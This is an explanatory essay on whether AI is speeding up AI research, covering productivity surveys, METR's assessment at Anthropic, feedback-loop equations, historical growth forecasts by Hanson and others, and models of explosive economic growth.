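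AI is also weak at finding out why something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the companies' own tests, earlier 2026 models generally outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. An agent making code faster can see after each attempt whether it is getting closer, while a researcher looking for a hidden fault may learn nothing from ten failed guesses.

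Test scores can overstate how much AI contributes to research, because much research is less tidy than the tests. They can also understate progress once models score near the maximum. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published papers, success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum in fifteen months, so the test can now show little further improvement.

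### How much faster people work

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic found this broadly plausible but thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so it doesn't show how much AI helps now. But it is still a good reason to distrust self-reported gains.

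METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The difference from Anthropic's fourfold figure may reflect better models, different work or a different question. In the same month, METR (2026) argued that the results of an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used to assess risk, provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

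Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not give the speed of research as a whole. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. A true fourfold gain would bring Anthropic close to twice its former pace if Redwood is right, but would make little difference if Anthropic is right. Much of the disagreement is about how severely computing power and other bottlenecks limit research.

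### An outside look at Anthropic

A better approach is to measure the speed of progress directly, which METR tried to do in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

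They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

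This result depends on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, this would mean that AI alone made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

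Progress has sped up for other reasons before. The best score on Epoch AI's own index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time companies started to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers got little help from AI then, so AI research can evidently speed up without being automated. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of most of that earlier acceleration.

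Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica adds that this judgement covers the next year. It is some evidence against the more pessimistic views of computing power as a limit, but outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR notes that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

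The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that its research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a confidential version was less definite, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

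Anthropic has since said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company already has. The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the exact date of the crossing matters little.

### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Even a clear doubling of Anthropic's pace would not show that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because the company's staff and computing power were growing too. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author also works at METR, made a rough calculation of whether the loop was strong enough on its own. Acceleration is self-sustaining in their model if

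r × g × k > 1

Here r is the returns to research, g is the proportional gain in research effort when AI improves by one point on Epoch's index, and k converts algorithmic efficiency into points. They set r at 1 and k at 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The required gain is then

g > 1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15 per cent per point

Gaining one point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. If that point then adds 15 per cent to research effort, effort has grown as much as efficiency. When r is 1, this is just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

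To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues went back to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. They assumed that AI did not yet make engineers measurably more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, then

g = ln 4 / 16 = 1.386 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point

Growth of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, made research about four times as productive. At the threshold rate, the same 16 points would have made it roughly ten times as productive. Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives 0.57, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be to reach the threshold.

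Several of these inputs are guesses. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. It also comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Human labour is only one input to research, so total research effort should rise by less than staff productivity. The value of k assumes that better algorithms raise scores just as more computing power does. The evidence on scale from Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. The value of r could easily be well above or below 1.

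The table shows how the comparison changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain implied per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 15% | 9% |
| r is 0.45, the bottom of Tadepalli's range | 34% | 9% |
| r is 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's range | 6% | 9% |
| Staff became twice as productive instead of four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff became four times as productive, but labour has an elasticity of one-third | 15% | 3% |

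If r is about 1.8 or more, the original figures would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. More realistic productivity figures suggest the opposite. Together, the figures suggest that the loop has probably been too weak to sustain itself so far, but the calculation cannot rule out that it has been strong enough.

The gain per point may also be rising, because 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If the first eight points made staff only 20 per cent more productive and the next eight produced the rest of the gain, each of the later points would have added about 15 per cent, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is likely, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The rapid growth in OpenAI's use of coding agents suggests the same. Chan and colleagues conclude that gains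 from AI have not yet reached the threshold, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Better measurements

Companies could replace some of the guesses with data they already have. One useful figure, which no company has published, is the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems to do research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the gain per point by multiplying this share by a measure of how far a better model can replace a larger quantity of AI labour. Older studies put that measure at about 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers for the gain to reach 15 per cent.

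Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to report how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A randomised trial could compare researchers using the newest model with researchers using an older one, which would measure the value of the extra capability without relying on impressions. Companies could also randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and computing power, but this would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

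How researchers spend their time also helps identify likely bottlenecks. As AI takes over some tasks, people should spend more of their day on those it does badly. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers researchers' time, the use of agents relative to the cost of human labour, and OpenAI's scores on its own version of the capability index.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form to the authorities and to independent auditors. Voluntary reports are incomplete and hard to compare. Anthropic publishes the share of work that Claude leads, while OpenAI publishes the hours its agents work, so these figures don't show which company has automated more of its research.

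## Predictions of how fast AI would advance

Some forecasters look for past events that resemble the automation of AI research and expect it to go roughly as those events did. Others work out how quickly each improvement in AI would lead to the next, using quantities such as r. Forecasts based on past events do not always predict slower progress, because growth has jumped before.

### Three eras of growth

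The best-known forecast based on history is in economist Robin Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Hanson divides the human past into three eras and treats growth within each as roughly steady.

| Era | Time to double | Speed compared with the era before | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | about 250 times as fast | 7 |
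| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times as fast | 10 |

In Kremer's model, growth speeds up smoothly as the population rises, whereas Hanson sees two sudden jumps in growth. The jump to farming took a few thousand years and the jump to industry took a few centuries, in each case less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Inventions such as writing and the computer came within an era and did not change its growth rate. On this view, the steady American growth of the past 150 years is evidence only of what happens between jumps.

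Hanson expected that another jump of similar size would cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives somewhat longer times, about three weeks and three months. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next jump is already overdue. Hanson also considered treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier era, with 16 doublings, and on that comparison the jump would come by about 2075.

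Hanson thought the most likely cause of rapid economic growth was a machine that could do most human mental work, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Companies could then produce new workers far faster than people can raise and educate children. The machines would not have to be smarter than people or improve themselves unusually fast, so he was forecasting rapid growth without an intelligence explosion.

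Two jumps are very little evidence, though, and one was four times as large as the other. The growth rate for foragers comes from just two population figures, about 10,000 at the start and 4 million at the end, and assumes steady growth over the two million years between them. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the early eras "pretty poor". The record gives some reason to think growth can jump again, but hardly any basis for predicting by how much.

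### Which past is the right comparison

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how fast AI would advance in a long series of blog posts and then in person in 2011. Hanson defended what psychologists call the outside view, predicting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring the details of the present one. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they plan it step by step. Hanson also thought it was far too easy to invent new theories about the distant future, and wanted people to test them first on things we know well.

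In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) answered with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a statistical pattern can break down when the conditions behind it change. For example, economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US central bank was restraining inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the trade-off shifted.

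Yudkowsky regards Moore's law as a pattern of the same kind, because it describes how fast chips improve when human brains do the research. He imagines researchers who think a million times as fast as people. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and as much as fits between Socrates's birth and Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. It's hard to believe they would still need 18 months for the next generation of chips, even if factories and experiments slowed them down.

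He also points out that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons. Hanson chose farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and an online commenter chose past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. The outside view works well for Christmas shopping because one Christmas is much like another, but it gives no way to choose among these comparisons.

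They also disagreed about what AI would add. Hanson calculated the effects of having many more minds of human quality. Yudkowsky expected larger gains from faster or better-designed minds, arguing that no number of chimpanzees could do a human researcher's work. He concluded that Hanson's estimates were too low. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a formal model doesn't mean it is negligible.

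Yudkowsky was right that a pattern produced by human researchers may not hold once AI replaces them. But his own approach yielded almost no numerical predictions. He thought an AI might take "months or years, or days or seconds" to improve itself to superintelligence, which rules out very little, whereas Hanson's forecast was specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong.

Yudkowsky knew this, and proposed that researchers study causes instead of trends. For instance, they could measure how chess programs improve with computing power and engineers' time, not just from year to year. Erdil and colleagues later did something close to this with Stockfish. Forecasters can use their estimates of r, and others like them, to quantify the mechanism.

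### Simulating the first year

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would happen after an AI company fully automated its research. They assumed that the company could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They also assumed that computing power would stay fixed and that nobody would pause the work for safety checks or legal review.

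They drew values at random from the ranges below and ran the simulation many times.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, after correcting for fixed computing power | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Factors of ten by which software could still improve | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the elasticity of the pace of progress to the number of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

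Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up in several ways. One calculation assumes that human or AI labour contributes half of research effort and computing power the other half, so thinking 30 times as fast raises the pace by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers, with λ at 0.6, raises it by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Multiplying the two gives a speed-up of 15 times. A survey of five AI researchers implied a speed-up of about 10 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious 8, noting that earlier AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

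For their middle value of r, they started with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They raised it to about 4, based on Eth and Davidson's reasons for thinking the published figures were too low, and then lowered it to 1.2, mainly because computing power would be fixed and returns would probably worsen over time. These adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so we cannot determine from the simulation whether r is above 1.

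How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is even less certain. They assumed that the first fully automated AI researcher would take 10^28 operations to train, compared with about 10^24 for a human brain over 30 years. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a ten-thousandfold gain. They guessed that better data and learning methods could add another factor of 10^4 to 10^10. Gains this large have no precedent in the field, since the largest gain in training efficiency they cite is about a hundredfold in three years.

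In the simulation, each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. After every doubling r falls by the same small amount, reaching zero at the limit. The results were:

| AI progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

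These are years of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software and half to more computing power, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

Using the middle values, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, counting a gain in capability as equivalent to extra researchers. An eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11 days. It then shortens slightly, to ten days, over about three months before lengthening again as software nears its limits. By the end of the year, software has doubled about 26 times. That is 6.5 years of software progress, equivalent to a little over three years of overall progress.

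If the pace had stayed at eight times the old one, there would have been 32 doublings, so in the middle case the initial jump matters far more than any later acceleration. The 60 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the size of that jump, and the evidence for that size is a small survey and some rough calculations. Acceleration matters more in the extreme runs, where r is high and the limits are far away.

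Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. But they think it shows that progress could easily be three times as fast over a year and might be ten times as fast, while thirty times would require a radically new approach to AI. Continued growth in computing power would raise these figures. All the percentages assume full automation, so they are not estimates of whether or when it will happen.

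### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues start from the present pace instead, with no initial jump, and calculate how long progress would take to become ten times as fast. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Nine doublings take

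4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress is more than ten times as fast, and a year's worth at the old pace takes about five weeks.

This result depends largely on the high value of λ, which implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the last, and progress takes about three years to become ten times as fast.

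The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and data. Ho and Whitfill's own correction for fixed computing power would bring all three central estimates of r below 1, so progress would slow down and never reach the tenfold pace. The year and a half is therefore best read as Chan and colleagues present it, as an illustration of how fast AI could advance if r stayed well above 1 and no bottleneck appeared.

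### The time each turn takes

In Jones's equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to finish a better AI system before it can use it. Ord calls the time one full loop takes the "generation time" and argues that forecasters have neglected it.

Suppose the first turn takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3, and so on. The total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

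Any number of turns can be completed before month 24, so an AI system's ability passes every finite level by then, even if each turn adds only the same fixed amount. But if every turn takes three months, only eight fit into 24 months and only 40 into ten years. Ability is then still finite on any given date, however large the improvement at each turn.

Shorter turns alone don't guarantee infinitely many turns in a finite time, either. If turn n takes 12/n months, the turns last 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 months and so on. Their length approaches zero, but their total has no limit, so the number that fit into the first ten years is finite, at about 12,000.

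Growth with a fixed generation time can still be extremely fast. For example, a measure of AI ability that starts at 2 and is squared every three months would reach 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after a year. This is faster than any exponential, because the percentage gain itself keeps rising. Yet there is no date at which the measure becomes infinite, so its graph has no vertical asymptote.

The usual equations hide this possibility because they raise A to a fixed power. With dA/dt = kA^r, where r is Ord's version of the exponent, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. But the equation

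dA/dt = A log A

gives A(t) = A₀^(e^t), which outruns every exponential and is finite at all times. In continuous equations such cases are rare. Once each turn takes some minimum time, Ord shows, all growth faster than exponential is of this kind. Monthly gains of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent would therefore be alarming, but they would not show that AI was heading towards infinity on a particular date.

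Hardly anyone expects AI progress to become literally infinite, so the practical question is how short each round of AI improving AI can get. Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor shows how much the length of a round affects the speed of growth. In Chicago in 1942, each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If all of them had emerged at once, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

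The loops in AI research vary enormously in length. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower loops keep up. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortened each turn of the loop, continue at a very fast but steady percentage rate once the turns could get no shorter, and finally level off.

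Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which a company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. The estimated chance of three years' progress in one year was 57 per cent with this change and 56 per cent without it. However, this version lets training runs keep getting shorter. If each new system still took three months, there would be only four a year, and each would have to deliver nine months of progress to add up to three years.

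A lower limit on generation time would not make the process slow by ordinary standards. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

### What forecasters expect

Surveys ask people for their overall judgement, which can reflect both history and the mechanism, but the answers are hard to compare because the questions differ. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. They then estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast, with as much improvement every year as there had been from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

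Jack Clark's May 2026 forecast in *Import AI 455* covers only automation. He puts the chance that a frontier model can "autonomously train a successor version of itself" at about 60 per cent by the end of 2028 and 30 per cent by the end of 2027. He argues that most AI research is unglamorous work that AI already does well, such as scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He gave 2027 a lower chance because AI had not yet shown much of the creativity that occasional breakthroughs require. Clark thinks that if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, current methods probably have a fundamental flaw.

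In interviews from August and September 2025, published in March 2026, 20 of 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly expected AI to develop from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but disagreed about when this would happen and how much progress would speed up afterwards.

Outside panels have given much later dates for a broader milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for AI that outperforms even highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening this century, and experts gave a similar figure. If it happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

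These dates don't strictly contradict Clark, because AI could automate AI research long before it could do every office job. But if research were automated by 2028 and each year then brought several years' worth of progress, it would be surprising if those jobs took another two decades. Most of the panel must therefore doubt that automation will come so soon, that it will speed up progress so much, or that progress in AI research will carry over to other work.

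Forecasts based on explicit models have also changed. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superintelligence. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that by December, improvements to the group's model had shifted its median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years. This shift, which came mostly from modelling the automation of AI research differently, was larger than the effect of new evidence about AI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that members of the group moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025, and two moved theirs earlier again in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again.

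### How the forecasts have turned out

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94 per cent by September.

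Expertise has not always made forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with an answer by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust the slower forecasts of AI capability. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because progress can be faster than people expected without accelerating.

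### Whether progress is already accelerating

The most widely used measure of the trend is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person would need. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2025 and then a big jump in early 2026 that METR could not measure reliably.

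The acceleration is less obvious over a shorter period. Clark lists time horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. They grew eightfold, tenfold and ninefold, which is very fast but fairly constant. The acceleration shows mainly in comparison with the years before 2022.

The measure can also exaggerate an acceleration. If a single mistake ruins a task, an AI system that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent the figure is about 690 steps, and at 99.99 per cent about 6,900. As reliability approaches 100 per cent, the time horizon grows without limit, although the system may be no better at any single difficult step. Ord warns that even an infinite time horizon would show only that the system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. METR's longest tasks take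 people about 16 hours, so the test cannot measure horizons much beyond that.

Other evidence suggests that the acceleration is real but has more than one cause. Epoch AI's index began rising faster in April 2024, when reasoning models were being developed and AI was doing little AI research. METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic covers only the period since October 2025. The feedback loop may therefore explain much of the latest acceleration at Anthropic, but it cannot explain the change that began in 2024.

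Many forecasters did not expect the faster pace to last. When the Forecasting Research Institute ran its survey in April and May 2026, the best AI system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours under a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, as in the years before 2024. The median date for reaching eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. If the time horizon doubled every three months, it would grow from 1.5 hours to eight in a little over seven months, around the end of 2026.

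## Predictions of economic growth

Faster progress in AI would not necessarily make economies grow faster. Steam power, electricity and computers each changed how people worked, but growth in the leading economies stayed close to 2 per cent a year. Anyone who predicts that AI will raise this rate has to explain why those technologies did not.

One reason is that even a famous technology was only a small part of the economy. Steam added only about 0.4 percentage points a year to British growth at its peak, which came about eighty years after Boulton and Watt started their first engines. Crafts estimates that it added about 0.2 points a year in the two decades before the peak and 0.3 points a year between 1870 and 1910.

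### Why automation left growth steady

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because machines together have taken over a large part of the economy's work. Aghion, Jones and Jones addressed this puzzle in a model first circulated in 2017. In his slides for the Hoover Institution (2025), Charles Jones presents AI in that model as a continuation of earlier automation by looms, steam engines, electric power and computers.

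They started from a simpler model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which production consists of many tasks and machines do a share α of them. If A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and L is labour, output is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

When people reinvest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output, and

growth of output per person = growth rate of A / (1 − α)

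The multiplier 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of tasks that machines do, also applies to machines that help to make machines. If technology improves by 1.33 per cent a year, output per person grows by 2 per cent a year when machines do a third of the tasks and by 4 per cent when they do two-thirds.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines did about 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. By Zeira's formula, this increase would have raised growth from 2 to 7 per cent a year. Capital's share of income, which in this model equals the automated share of tasks (α), should also have risen to 81 per cent, but it rose only from 35 to 42 per cent.

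Aghion, Jones and Jones resolved the puzzle by treating the tasks as complements. When machines take over a task, its output becomes cheaper, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on work that machines cannot do, such as nursing and teaching. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. New automation raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, while cheaper machine output lowers it. If machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the two effects can cancel out, keeping growth constant as automation spreads.

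The balance breaks down if machines can do everything, because labour then drops out of the formula and output is Y = AK. Suppose people reinvest 20 per cent of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. The growth rate is then 0.2A − 0.05, which is 3 per cent when A is 0.4. Doubling A to 0.8 raises the growth rate to 11 per cent, and each further improvement raises it again. Economists call this continual rise in the percentage growth rate explosive growth. If machines also do all the research that improves A, then in the equations output can become infinite in finite time.

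### How much automation would be enough

Full automation of everything is a distant condition. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, show that growth could become explosive long before that. Their model divides research into separate sectors, so that an improvement in one can speed up work in the others. Growth is explosive if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

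Each f is the share of human work that AI has taken over in one activity: f_Y in producing goods and services, f_S in research on AI software, f_H in research on chips, and f_A in research on all other technology. The β for each kind of research measures how fast its ideas become harder to find, and 1/β corresponds to r, the returns to research. As before, α is capital's share of income, so 1 − α is labour's.

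The formula is easier to understand as a calculation of the feedback from a small increase in AI labour. AI labour depends on how good the software is, how good the chips are, and how much companies spend on chips. Suppose AI labour rises by 1 per cent.

Software research effort rises by f_S per cent, because AI does that share of the work. This improves software by f_S/β_S per cent, which raises AI labour by the same percentage. By the same reasoning, chip research raises AI labour by f_H/β_H per cent.

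These two terms describe a technological loop. The other two describe an economic loop, in which AI raises output and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Automated production raises output by f_Y per cent. Other research directly raises it by f_A/β_A per cent, which becomes f_A/((1 − α)β_A) per cent once people have invested in more buildings and equipment. If spending on chips grows as fast as output, AI labour also rises by these percentages.

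When the four terms sum to more than 1, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour leads to an increase of more than 1 per cent in the next round, and growth accelerates. This sum plays the same role as the reproduction number in Burtsev's model.

Davidson and colleagues set β to 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other technology. These values correspond to an r of 1, 5 and about 0.3, close to the estimates for AI software, Moore's law and the American economy. With labour's share of income at about 0.6, the last term is f_A/(0.6 × 3.1), or 0.54 f_A.

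| Work that AI takes over | Value of the term at 100% automation | Share needed if AI automates nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | 1 | just over 100% |
| Software research | 1 | just over 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| All other research | 0.54 | cannot reach the threshold |

If AI takes over the same share f of every kind of work, the condition is

f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) > 1

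so f has to exceed 1/7.54, or about 13 per cent. Automating 20 per cent of chip research would be enough on its own. Fully automating software research would bring the economy exactly to the threshold, where a little automation anywhere else would push it over.

Automating all research in medicine, energy and materials would not be enough by itself, because ideas in the rest of the economy become harder to find so quickly. Chips matter most because research on them has been so productive, which makes the 13 per cent figure sensitive to Moore's law. If r for chips were 1 instead of 5, AI would have to take over about 28 per cent of all work.

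### The loops through chips and investment

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI fully automates software research but only 5 per cent of the work in the other sectors. The sum of the four terms is then

1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.54) = 1.33

The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that the equations give infinite output at that date. In reality, a shortage of something such as energy or materials would limit growth first, so the result is best read as a sign of how quickly growth could accelerate.

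When r is exactly 1, AI software would keep improving at a constant percentage rate on a fixed stock of chips. The small amount of automation outside software makes such a difference because more or better chips raise that rate. The better software then speeds up chip research and raises output, which pays for more chips. Chip research accounts for 0.25 of the 0.33 by which the sum exceeds the threshold, production for 0.05 and other research for 0.03.

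The extra automation can also make up for a weaker software loop, within limits. If r for software were 0.45, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, the sum would be only 0.78. AI would then have to do about 8.4 per cent of the work outside software research to reach the threshold.

A larger problem is that the condition contains no delays, so it shows whether growth would eventually accelerate but not how soon. If each turn of the chip loop takes at least two years, at most three turns fit into the six years of the simulation.

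The investment loop has delays too, although investors can shorten them by paying for chips before AI raises output. The present boom in data centres is well ahead of any visible effect on growth. In the model, AI's contribution to the economy pays for the next round of chips, but the money for the present boom comes from outside the loop, and investors will eventually stop spending if the extra output never arrives.

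Software took over far more than 20 per cent of the tasks in chip design decades ago, yet chip progress did not accelerate. One possible explanation is that the older design programs could not use unlimited computing power. A program that routes wires produces the same layout sooner on a faster computer, but it does not invent a better kind of transistor. So we should read f as a measure of how much research effort rises when AI labour becomes more abundant, which can be small even when machines do most of the tasks.

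Complementary tasks make the difference larger. The simple form of the condition implies an elasticity of substitution σ of 1 between tasks, so AI's share of the value of all work stays the same however abundant AI labour becomes. If σ is instead 0.5 and AI starts with a 13 per cent share, a tenfold increase in AI labour cuts that share to about 1.5 per cent, provided AI takes over no new tasks. The loop therefore weakens as AI labour grows. Davidson and colleagues found that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The main question is therefore the speed of automation, on which there is historical evidence.

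### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti call bottleneck tasks "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but Jones points out that nobody is 100 million times as productive.

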